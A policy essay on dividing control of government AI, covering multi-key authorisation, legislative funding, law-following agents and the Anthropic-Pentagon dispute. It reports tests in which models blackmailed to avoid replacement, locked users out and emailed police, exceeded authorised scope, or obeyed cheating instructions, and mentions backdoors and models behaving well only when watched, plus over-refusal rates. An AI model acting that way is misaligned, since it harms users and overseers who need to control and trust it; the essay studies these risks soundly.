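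The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. Suppose 100 officials each decide 1,000 claims and each gets 5% wrong for reasons of their own, for 5,000 errors in all. A program with one faulty rule could make the same number. Retraining one official would prevent about 50 of the human errors, whereas correcting the program's rule would prevent all 5,000. This is an advantage of automation, and Australia could have used it by correcting its program as soon as the tribunal began to reject averaging. To ensure that such corrections are made, a legislature could require an agency that loses a case over a general rule either to appeal or to apply the decision to everyone in the same position.

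## How can control of a government's AI be divided?

Under Robodebt, one department ran the program, kept the records and could cancel a debt before a judge ruled on it. Many people outside the department knew something was wrong, but for about four years none of them could stop the program. A legislature that wants to avoid this can divide control of an AI system into six powers and give them to different people.

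| Power | What the holder decides | Who might hold it for the housing benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | Whether the government may use AI for this task | The legislature |
| Paying | How much of it the government can buy and run | The legislature, in a yearly budget |
| Writing instructions | What the system tries to do and what it must refuse | The ministry, in public |
| Operating | Which cases it handles, and when | Caseworkers |
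| Seeing the records | Who can find out what it did | The auditor, the courts, and claimants for their own files |
| Switching off | Whether it keeps running | A judge |

The division fails if one person holds two powers that together let him misuse the system and hide it. Suppose Ms Lind's minister writes the instructions and also decides who sees the records. He adds an instruction to review opposition districts first and most strictly. The legislature has authorised and funded the reviews, and the caseworkers see an ordinary list of cases. A judge could switch the system off but knows of no reason to. The minister holds only two of the six powers, but the people who hold the other four don't know they need to use them.

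Some pairs of powers are much less dangerous. A legislature that both authorises a system and pays for it can cut off its funding, but can't direct it against anyone. The combination becomes dangerous when someone who directs the system, by writing its instructions or operating it, can also hide the records or prevent others from turning it off.

A bad ruler could abuse the off switch too, for instance by halting payments to a region that voted against him. One safeguard is to let any of several people pause a system for up to three days, but require a judge's consent for a longer pause. Payments already approved would continue during the three days.

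### Approval and money from the legislature

The simplest way to divide control is to bar an agency from using AI for a dangerous purpose until the legislature agrees. The US military mostly sets its own rules for AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that autonomous weapons are governed only by a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI models.

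The Pentagon already expects to change the directive. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected the policy to change more often. A rule that the Pentagon can rewrite whenever its needs change restrains its staff much more than its leaders. A statute is harder to change, which helps against a bad ruler but is a drawback when the technology changes quickly.

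Prior approval has other weaknesses. After the legislature votes on a system, the supplier may replace the underlying model within months, and the ministry can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. The law would have to say which changes need a new vote. Agencies can also start building before they ask for approval. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that on 3 December the Pentagon set milestones for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to be ready by next October, although support in Congress looked doubtful. This is legal because existing law lets the president create such commands himself. But it is much harder for Congress to refuse a command that already has a general, a staff and contracts.

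A legislature can also attach conditions to the money it approves. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill does this on a small scale by restricting officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists two sections that limit travel funds for Michael's office. Such conditions put pressure on officials without stopping soldiers' pay, but an official who is willing to give up travel can ignore them.

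The president is more likely to veto bigger conditions. Some Democrats want to bar money for the war with Iran unless Congress authorises the war. The president would probably veto a separate bill, so they have tried to attach the condition to legislation that the government needs. In July most House Democrats also voted against their chamber's whole defence bill. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that supporting anything in defence meant "de facto supporting this war", according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason, which also delayed its rules on autonomous weapons, safeguards that Democrats had largely written.

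A legislature's control over funding is also weaker when it approves the money all at once. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drones through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the wider request into the ordinary yearly budget. Their stated reason was stable funding, but the change would also give Congress a chance to refuse every year. Even a yearly vote restrains software less than it restrains an army, because once a ministry has bought a system, using it on another thousand families costs very little.

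### More than one supplier

Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk that a flaw or hidden loyalty in one model affects every office. The Senate bill includes sections on competition in AI procurement and on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform. Forethought wants any future government AI project to guarantee access so that no single company ends up in control.

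Extra suppliers can make things worse under a bad ruler, though, because he needs only one that will agree. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of refusing an unlawful job, whether because of its contract or the way it trained its model. If the ruler can choose among four companies that decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse falls to about 6%.

The law could require two suppliers' systems to agree before the government acts. For example, one company's agent might prepare a list of benefit payments to stop, while another company's model checks each case against the statute and blocks those that don't fit. With the same invented numbers, an unlawful order would get through 25% of the time instead of 50%. The two models would have to make different mistakes, which is hard to guarantee when companies train on much of the same text. Someone other than the minister would also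 have to choose the second supplier.

### Approval by several officials

Forethought also suggests multi-party authorisation, where a dangerous order takes effect only if several people approve it. In software, each person could hold a digital key, and the system would ignore any order without enough valid signatures.

Take an AI agent that can freeze bank accounts. The finance minister wants to freeze the accounts of everyone who has donated to the opposition, and the law requires three of five key-holders to approve any mass freeze. Say that each of them would obey an unlawful order with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that at least three obey is:

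10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The minister succeeds about 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% if he needed only one official. If each key-holder approves a lawful order 95% of the time, allowing for illness, caution and lost keys, three or more of them will approve it about 99.9% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Unlawful order passes | Lawful order passes |
|---|---|---|
| One official acting alone | 20% | 95% |
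| Three of five | 5.8% | 99.9% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 97.7% |
| All five | 0.03% | 77.4% |

Requiring three of five officials to approve an order is better than relying on a single official in both columns, because a lawful order no longer depends on one person being available and willing. Requiring all five is a bad rule for anything urgent. Requiring four of five seems good for mass freezes, since a few days' delay seldom does terrible harm and a wrongful freeze can ruin people.

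These figures depend heavily on the key-holders deciding independently. If one leader appoints all five and they act alike, the chance of obedience returns to 20%, however many signatures the law requires. Loyalists who always obey also weaken the rule. With one loyalist among the five, the minister needs two of the other four, and his chance rises to about 18%. With two, he needs only one of the other three, and his chance is about 49%, more than double what it would be with a single independent official. With three, he is certain to get enough signatures.

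The minister can also improve his chances by trying repeatedly. If he gives ten unlawful orders and the key-holders consider each one afresh, he has about a 45% chance of getting at least one approved under a three-of-five rule. Under a four-of-five rule, the chance is about 6.5%. The law could make repeated attempts riskier by sending every refused order to the legislature.

Who appoints the key-holders, and who can dismiss them, therefore matters more than how many there are. In the United States, under the unitary executive theory, the president could dismiss any key-holder inside the executive branch. Congress can't easily use its own people instead, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Judges are the best remaining option. They already approve search warrants before the police act, and the president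 can't fire them or cut their pay. But judges can act only on a case or application brought to them, and they don't take part in battlefield decisions.

Whoever administers the software could delete the rule that requires signatures. The key-holders should therefore have to approve changes to that rule too, and someone outside the ministry should be able to see any attempt to change it.

### How much force may one person command?

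Forethought proposes a legal cap on how much autonomous force any one person can command, to replace the limit that human soldiers place on a commander. Forethought also mentions geofencing, in which software stops a weapon from working in certain places.

Suppose one general commands an army's 10,000 armed drones and has a 20% chance of obeying an order to join a coup, which would bring in the whole fleet. If each commander may control at most 200 drones, the army needs 50 commanders. With the same 20% chance for each, an average of ten would obey, bringing 2,000 drones. If they decide independently, the chance that at least half the fleet joins is about two in a million.

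Real commanders talk to one another and wait to see who is winning, so the true chance would be far higher. More fundamentally, a coup may not need half the fleet. President Yoon's soldiers had one parliament building to clear, and 200 armed drones might have been enough. A cap low enough to prevent that could make the army useless against an invasion.

Geofencing deals with this better, because the cap can be very low at home and higher abroad. The software could refuse to arm any drone within the country's borders without a judge's approval, except against an incoming attack. A bad ruler would try to exploit this exception, since he could claim that an attack was under way.

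A cap also fails if the 50 commanders only pass orders on. If their superior can within minutes replace any who refuse, or can send instructions directly to the drones, he commands all 10,000. The law would have to count everyone who can control the weapons, including the engineers who can update their software.

Some weapons must fire too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. Michael told the Senate hearing that the planned Golden Dome missile shield might use interceptors in space to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. Officials could approve the conditions for firing in advance, and several of them would have to agree to any change. Advance approval seems reasonable for a weapon that can only hit missiles, but it would be reckless for one that can hit people.

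### AI for legislatures and courts

Dividing powers achieves little if one branch is much more capable than the others. A ministry with thousands of AI agents could produce more rules, contracts and decisions than a committee with 20 staff could read. Fisher proposed giving legislatures and courts their own AI. Forethought adds practical measures, including training for lawmakers and judges, tools built for their work, technical experts on temporary placements, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress closed it in 1995.

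The executive already has a head start in access to new AI models. According to Forethought, a recent executive order gives some parts of the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An equal-access rule could require that the legislature and the courts can get any model an agency gets, on the same day and the same terms.

A committee could use such a model to test the housing benefit system. Its staff would invent 10,000 claimants in matched pairs, identical except that one lives in a government district and the other in an opposition district, and run them through the ministry's software. If the system stopped payments to 4% of the first group and 9% of the second, the committee could ask the minister to explain the difference. The staff could also do this without AI, but it would take months.

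The test works only if the ministry has to hand over the software and its real instructions. Without them, even a powerful model is little help to a committee. The Dutch parliament needed the full text of the tax administration's memo to understand it, but did not need AI.

If the legislature's AI runs on the executive's computers, officials could read a committee's questions or cut off its access during a dispute. Legislatures and courts therefore need their own contracts and budgets. They should also be wary of using the same model as the ministry. If the model mistakes Ms Lind's back pay for a permanent raise when the ministry stops her payments, it may repeat the mistake when a judge uses it to summarise her appeal.

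Of these proposals, equal access hinders a good ruler least, because it takes nothing away from the executive. For the same reason, it restrains a bad ruler only if the legislature and the courts already have effective powers.

### The US defence bill for 2027

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence policy bill, every year for decades, so it is one of the few reliable ways to put rules on military AI into law. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved different versions for fiscal 2027.

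| Subject | Senate committee's version | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Puts the Pentagon's existing review process into law and requires human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets | No comparable rules in published summaries of its technology provisions |
| Human responsibility | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | None in those summaries |
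| AI incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A programme to identify, track, analyse and fix problems and vulnerabilities |
| Faster adoption | Urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology | A framework for deploying AI models rapidly |

The Senate details come from Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes the House incident programme and deployment framework, and MeriTalk later listed the incident programme in the bill that the full House passed. These short summaries may leave things out, but the House seems to have been more interested in finding faults in AI than in deciding who may command it.

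The Senate text would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several other Democratic bills.

These rules are useful against malfunctions and careless commanders but much less so against a bad ruler, because they hardly divide control. One obedient general could supervise the drones, keep the records and hold the off switch, and still exercise "ultimate human responsibility". A weapon that carried out an unlawful order perfectly would not obviously count as a failure, unintended behaviour or a near miss, so perhaps nobody would have to report it. The requirement to keep records of target selection could be the most valuable part if someone outside the chain of command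 is allowed to read them.

The Senate text also assigns testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds. Congress would also have to protect that budget, or the office would have a legal duty it couldn't afford to perform.

The bill had not become law by early December. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60. Staff started negotiating a compromise in September anyway. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still predicted that a bill would pass, though Smith was unsure whether President Trump would sign it.

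On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a large package that might include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Thune said negotiations were continuing and the text might appear that weekend. Until it does, outsiders can't tell which of the AI rules have survived. If the package fails, Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, could write a stricter bill, but they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

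### Germany's parliamentary version

Germany's Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, has more formal power over military force than the US Congress in some ways, although the chancellor's usual majority there may make it a weaker check. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's consent to send armed forces into action abroad, except in an emergency, and a 2005 law lets the Bundestag withdraw that consent. An American president, by contrast, can order a strike before settling the matter with Congress. The Bundestag's budget committee also votes on individual arms contracts above a threshold long set at €25 million.

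The chancellor's majority weakens this check. The Bundestag has approved nearly every deployment governments have requested. In November 2001, some members of Gerhard Schröder's coalition opposed sending troops to support the war in Afghanistan. Schröder tied the decision to a vote of confidence, so they could defeat the deployment only by bringing down their own government. He won with two votes more than he needed.

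The 2005 law would also need rewriting for autonomous weapons, because it defines a deployment by whether German soldiers take part in armed operations. A soldier who steers a drone from a base in Germany probably takes part, but a government could argue that a fleet needing almost no soldiers falls outside the definition.

Germany divides access to records more usefully than the United States does. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry, and a quarter of the defence committee's members can make that committee investigate a military matter with the same powers. In Congress, the majority party controls the committees that issue subpoenas, so Democrats in the minority could ask about DOGE's contract tool but could not compel an answer.

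The German opposition used this power in 2013, after the defence ministry spent more than €500 million on a surveillance drone called Euro Hawk and then abandoned it. The ministry had to produce its files, and the minister, Thomas de Maizière, had to testify about when he had learned of the problems. The coalition's majority on the committee then cleared him, and the opposition published its disagreement.

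## Should a government's AI refuse unlawful orders?

No matter how a legislature divides control of an AI system, somebody still gives it orders, and a bad ruler's orders may be illegal. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in sensitive government work be loyal to the officials who use them, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order. It would also refuse to carry out a lawful order by illegal means. For example, if a minister asked it for evidence of benefit fraud, it would not hack into claimants' phones to get it.

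They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its user into trouble. A drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit for the same reason. The prospect of trouble is a weak restraint on an American president, because in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

Governments may not choose law-following agents on their own, because every legal limit makes an agent less useful to someone who wants to break the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) mentions a prediction, so far unfulfilled, that society would reject autonomous agents until someone had a credible way to make them safe.

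### The comparison with soldiers and civil servants

American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. Civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though O'Keefe and colleagues say the extent of that right is unclear. They argue that a state which expects its human staff to refuse such orders should expect the same of the software that replaces them.

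The threat of punishment does not apply to software. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will lose his eyesight unless he gets a daily dose of medicine. To punish him for an insult, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and forges the same note, he may have nobody to sue. The system is not a legal person, the medical staff acted on a note they thought was real, and the state may be immune.

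O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for precedents for this status in existing law, including Spain's. But a duty has little effect by itself if nobody can punish the agent for breaking it. The more important part of the proposal is that developers should build agents to obey the law, and that a government should have to demonstrate that an agent does so before using it in a sensitive job.

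### Which laws, and whose reading of them?

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to the basic rules against injuring other people. They do not want agents to follow every law. An agent must not help to murder anyone, but helping someone to jaywalk matters much less.

One reason to keep the list short is that enforcing a law in every case can make it too strict. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, warn that automatic compliance could have the same effect. Existing law can also be too lenient. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. For example, a police officer who reads one activist's public posts does little damage, but an AI agent could read every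 citizen's posts every day.

In an online discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the idea, a critic argued that the list is unnecessary because an AI system that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true when the person giving the orders is decent, but a system that follows a bad ruler's preferences could break even obviously good laws.

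The agent also needs a way to judge whether an order is legal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a strange conclusion and then act on it throughout the government. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, since that ties its judgement to a human authority. The prediction would have to ignore the chance that someone bribes the judge, hides the evidence or gets a pardon. This method has a large gap because many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The agent could consult a human lawyer on hard cases, but asking about every order would remove much of the benefit of automation.

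The workshop report asks whether an agent should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose, a question on which human judges differ. Whichever method a government chooses will apply to all its agents at once. If one trial judge could change how every agent reads a law, that judge would have enormous power. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

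### An order for journalists' tax records

Suppose an aide to the president tells an AI agent at the Internal Revenue Service to pull the tax records of 40 journalists who have criticised the president. American tax returns are confidential, and an employee who deliberately opens one without authority commits a crime. The president may obtain a named person's return, but only by personally signing a written request that gives a specific reason. He must later report such requests to a congressional committee.

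If the agent simply obeys, it finds the 40 taxpayer numbers, opens the returns and sends the aide a summary a few minutes later. No employee has to agree, so people outside the White House may never find out.

An agent that must refuse clearly illegal orders checks the order against the statute, finds no signed request, and declines. The aide then asks a political appointee at the tax agency to order a "compliance check on freelance writers" and attach the same 40 names. Tax officials may open returns for genuine tax work, so this order is not clearly illegal, and the agent carries it out.

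An agent with a duty to consult an independent lawyer would pause at the second order and send the lawyer both the order and the list. The lawyer would ask how the appointee chose the names. If his only answer was that the White House supplied them, the lawyer could block the search. If the check was genuine, the review would delay the agency by perhaps a day.

| Order | Plain obedience | Refuse clear illegality | Ask an independent lawyer |
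|---|---|---|---|
| The aide asks by email | Opens the returns | Refuses | Refuses |
| An appointee calls it a compliance check | Opens the returns | Opens the returns | Waits while the lawyer asks how he chose the names |
| The president signs a request that gives a reason | Opens the returns | Probably opens the returns | Waits while the lawyer considers whether the request punishes journalists for their work |

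The signed request is the hardest of the three because it may satisfy the tax statute and still violate the First Amendment's protection of the press. The lawyer could reasonably decide either way, but the request would at least leave a record with the president's name on it.

The option to consult a lawyer helps only if the agent recognises when to use it. The appointee could have one agent turn the names into taxpayer numbers and another open the returns for a list of numbers, and neither step would look suspicious. A fixed rule would be more reliable than the agent's suspicion. For instance, any order for the records of specific people could go to the lawyer unless the agency's ordinary selection process had produced it.

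The aide could also keep rewording his email. If an agent refuses an illegal order 95% of the time and judges each version independently, sending 20 versions gives him about a 64% chance that it obeys at least one. The system should therefore keep a record of refusals and send any similar order to the lawyer.

A human official once received a comparable order. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of supporters and staff of George McGovern, President Nixon's election opponent, and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and later gave it to congressional investigators. He refused the order, but he also sought a second opinion, kept the evidence and eventually reported it, which an agent that only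 refused would not have done.

### Refusing, reporting and obstructing

An agent refuses when it withholds its own work. It reports when it tells someone outside the chain of command about the order, and it obstructs when it tries to stop other people from carrying the order out. The 2025 proposal is about refusal. In their 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could automatically alert Congress in appropriate cases. Forethought favours automatically flagging suspicious AI behaviour to a congressional committee or a court that handles secret cases.

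| Response | What the agent does about the 40 journalists | What happens if the order was lawful after all |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Leaves the returns closed and names the rule that the order breaks | The official loses time and has to ask a person |
| Report | Also sends the order to an inspector or a committee | An innocent official faces questions, and confidential information may spread |
| Obstruct | Also locks the aide's account or hides the files | Software has disabled part of a lawful government |

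Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on its model Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model went well beyond refusal. When testers gave it access to computer tools, an instruction to act boldly and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, it often locked the users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. A bad ruler could exploit this by planting false evidence against an opponent for an AI agent to report.

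Even a small error rate would produce many mistaken refusals, because most orders are lawful. Suppose an agency's AI agents receive 100,000 orders a year, of which 20 are illegal. If they refuse 95% of the illegal orders and 1% of the lawful ones, they will make 19 correct refusals and about 1,000 mistaken ones.

If the AI also reported every refusal to an inspector in confidence, the inspector would receive about 20 reports a week, which a small team could handle. If the reports went to the police or the press instead, about 1,000 false accusations a year would do great harm. It is therefore probably best for the AI to refuse and to report to one fixed, confidential body. Obstruction is much harder to defend, because an AI that secretly works against its users when it is right will also do so when it is wrong.

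Human tax officials already have a duty of this kind. Federal law bars the president and most of his senior officials from asking the tax agency to start or stop an audit of a particular person. An employee who receives such a request must report it to the inspector general for tax administration. Congress could extend that duty to the agency's software under the same principle.

### Do models keep to their limits?

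AI companies already tell their models to obey the law. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules prohibits its models from engaging in illegal activity, and Anthropic's principles for Claude steer it away from illegal acts. But O'Keefe and colleagues said in 2025 that it was unclear how well the models followed the law in practice.

Models have become much better at legal reasoning. On LegalBench, a set of legal tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly about 82% of the time but recalled the rules correctly only about 59% of the time. The workshop report says GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points above GPT-3.5 on the same tests. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. These results don't show whether a model would refuse unlawful orders, because an AI that helps a ruler break the law needs to know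 the law as much as one that follows it.

Evidence on whether AI models obey the right requests is less encouraging. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 refused between 85% and 99% of forbidden requests and complied with only 71% to 85% of acceptable ones. These tests measured whether the model would produce content that OpenAI forbids. An official's unlawful order may be harder to spot because it can look like routine work.

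*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models. In one experiment, participants earned more for higher die rolls and told either another person or a model how to report the results. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models were far more likely than people to comply. A warning against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. Lying about a die roll is very different from opening journalists' tax returns, but the result supports the fear that models will obey where some officials would refuse.

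Models can also break rules that nobody has asked them to break. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which 16 models from several companies each worked for an invented firm. Many resorted to blackmail when they learned that the firm was about to replace them, and direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

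None of these tests asked a model to judge a disguised order from a senior official, as the tax agency's agent would have to. Until someone runs that test, a legislature should treat a model's refusals as a backup and keep the approvals and records that divided control provides.

### Unclear law and convenient legal opinions

An agent that refused every order that might be unlawful would stop a lot of lawful work, while one that refused only blatant crimes would be easy to fool. When the law is unclear, the agent's default could depend on whether anyone can undo a mistake. It could make a benefit payment, which the ministry can recover later, but wait before opening the journalists' returns, because nobody can make the aide forget what he has read.

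A bad ruler may also remove doubt about whether an order is lawful by having his own lawyers approve it. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and he usually leaves this to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In August 2002 the office secretly advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. An AI agent that accepted the office's opinions as law would have treated waterboarding as legal. But if Congress required AI agents to ignore those opinions, the agents would be overruling the president's lawyers, and the Supreme Court might hold that Congress can't require this.

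In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) believe there are good arguments that Congress can, but they want a stronger case because the current Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power. A more modest rule would let an agent rely on a legal opinion only after Congress had received a copy. The president would keep the power to interpret the law but could no longer use it in secret.

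The independent lawyer's approval may also be worth little if the president can dismiss her. Congress could instead require the agency to get a judge's order before its software opens a named critic's records.

### Refusal in war

Whether an attack is lawful often depends on facts that an AI system can't check. Outdated intelligence was reportedly part of the reason the US strike hit the school in Minab. A law-following agent with the same intelligence might have taken the school for a lawful target and gone ahead with the strike.

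An AI that wrongly refuses orders is also dangerous. An enemy that learns what makes a weapon refuse to fire can mark its own command posts as hospitals or feed the weapon false data. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how far a military should build in limits that commanders cannot easily override, and how to prevent an adversary from exploiting them. Forethought accepts that slower adoption is risky, because a democracy that can't compete with foreign rivals may not survive.

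These are good reasons to keep human officers in charge of judging targets abroad, but they apply much less to a ruler's use of the army at home. An agent that refuses to plan the arrest of opposition politicians gives a foreign enemy very little to exploit. The strictest limits should therefore cover the use of force against the country's own citizens and institutions, except to defend against an actual attack.

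### Who decides what the AI refuses?

One objection to letting an AI system refuse a president's order is that voters elected the president and not the system. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the system would be applying law made by an elected legislature, which they think is more legitimate than leaving the limits to the values of whichever company built the model. When Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 in 2024, many people concluded that the company had built its employees' politics into the product. A law has at least been through a public procedure, and voters can elect people to change it.

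A refusal also leaves the president free to ask a human official, but this only works while the government still has officials who can do the job. If nobody left at the tax agency can open a return by hand, the agent's refusal becomes a veto. A government that relies on law-following AI should keep some trained staff who can carry out a refused order under their own names. The aide would then have to find someone willing to risk prison, as he would have before the agency used AI.

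The most serious objection is that whoever trains the system can change what it refuses. An engineer can retrain a model or give it new instructions, while a soldier's conscience is hard to change. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that a hidden backdoor could disable the model's legal limits, and that an agent might follow the law only while people are watching it.

A 2025 paper suggests that Congress fund government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The government would have to repeat the test after every update, and the people who hold the keys for dangerous orders should also have to approve any change to the legal limits. Suppliers may add their own limits, as Anthropic did before its dispute with the Pentagon. The paper also considers computer chips that would run only certified agents, and a rule that courts could cancel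 official directives issued by lawless agents. Cancellation would work even after the ruler has tampered with the model, as long as people still obey the courts.

A ruler who controls the engineers, the testers and the courts can defeat all of these safeguards, but no longer with a single email. He has to find people who will change the model and hide the change, and any of them may refuse, make a mistake or talk.

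### A narrower duty

If legislators cannot agree on a list of laws, they could adopt the minimum that Forethought suggests, which is that government AI should not help to undermine the constitutional order. It would refuse, for example, to plan the arrest of members of parliament or to falsify an election result, but would otherwise follow instructions. Such orders are rare, so it should rarely refuse by mistake. Politicians of all parties have a reason to want the rule because any of them may be in opposition one day.

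The narrow duty would not protect the 40 journalists or stop the minister from cutting housing benefit in opposition districts. Both abuses are serious, but neither overturns the constitution by itself. A ruler who weakens his opponents through many such abuses might never give an order that the agent recognises as an attack on the constitution.

Forethought also concedes that it is hard to decide what counts as undermining the constitutional order. In a real crisis, both sides usually claim to be defending the constitution, as President Yoon did when he declared martial law. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a proposal from the forecast *AI 2027* that military AI could stay out of ambiguous crises and leave them to human soldiers.

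Inaction can help either side. In South Korea it helped parliament, because soldiers who did little gave members time to vote. If an armed mob had surrounded the building instead, a security force that did nothing would have helped the mob. The rule could therefore require agents, during a disputed emergency, to refuse to act against parliament, the courts or the election authorities, but to keep protecting them. A final court order would determine what the agents did next.

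## Can an AI supplier act as a check on the state?

A company that sells AI to a government can refuse to let officials use it for certain purposes. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused the Pentagon two such uses, and the Trump administration tried to cut it off from government business. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results in ruling on the administration's actions.

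### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military customers use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first and gave the company a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

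That autumn, in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for office work, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

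Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. His threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

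Accounts of why the talks failed differ. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) mentions reports that Anthropic had asked about Claude's role in the capture of President Maduro, and that officials disliked the company's answers about automated missile defence. According to a leaked company memo, the talks instead failed over the phrase "analysis of bulk acquired data", which covered information from commercial data brokers. Irpan supports Anthropic and was repeating other people's accounts, but the memo's explanation is consistent with Amodei's worry about gaps in the law.

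### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the statutes send challenges to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases it covers | Sensitive defence systems | Information technology across the government |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
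| What the court thought the law targets | Covert sabotage | Changes to what a product does, whatever the motive |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

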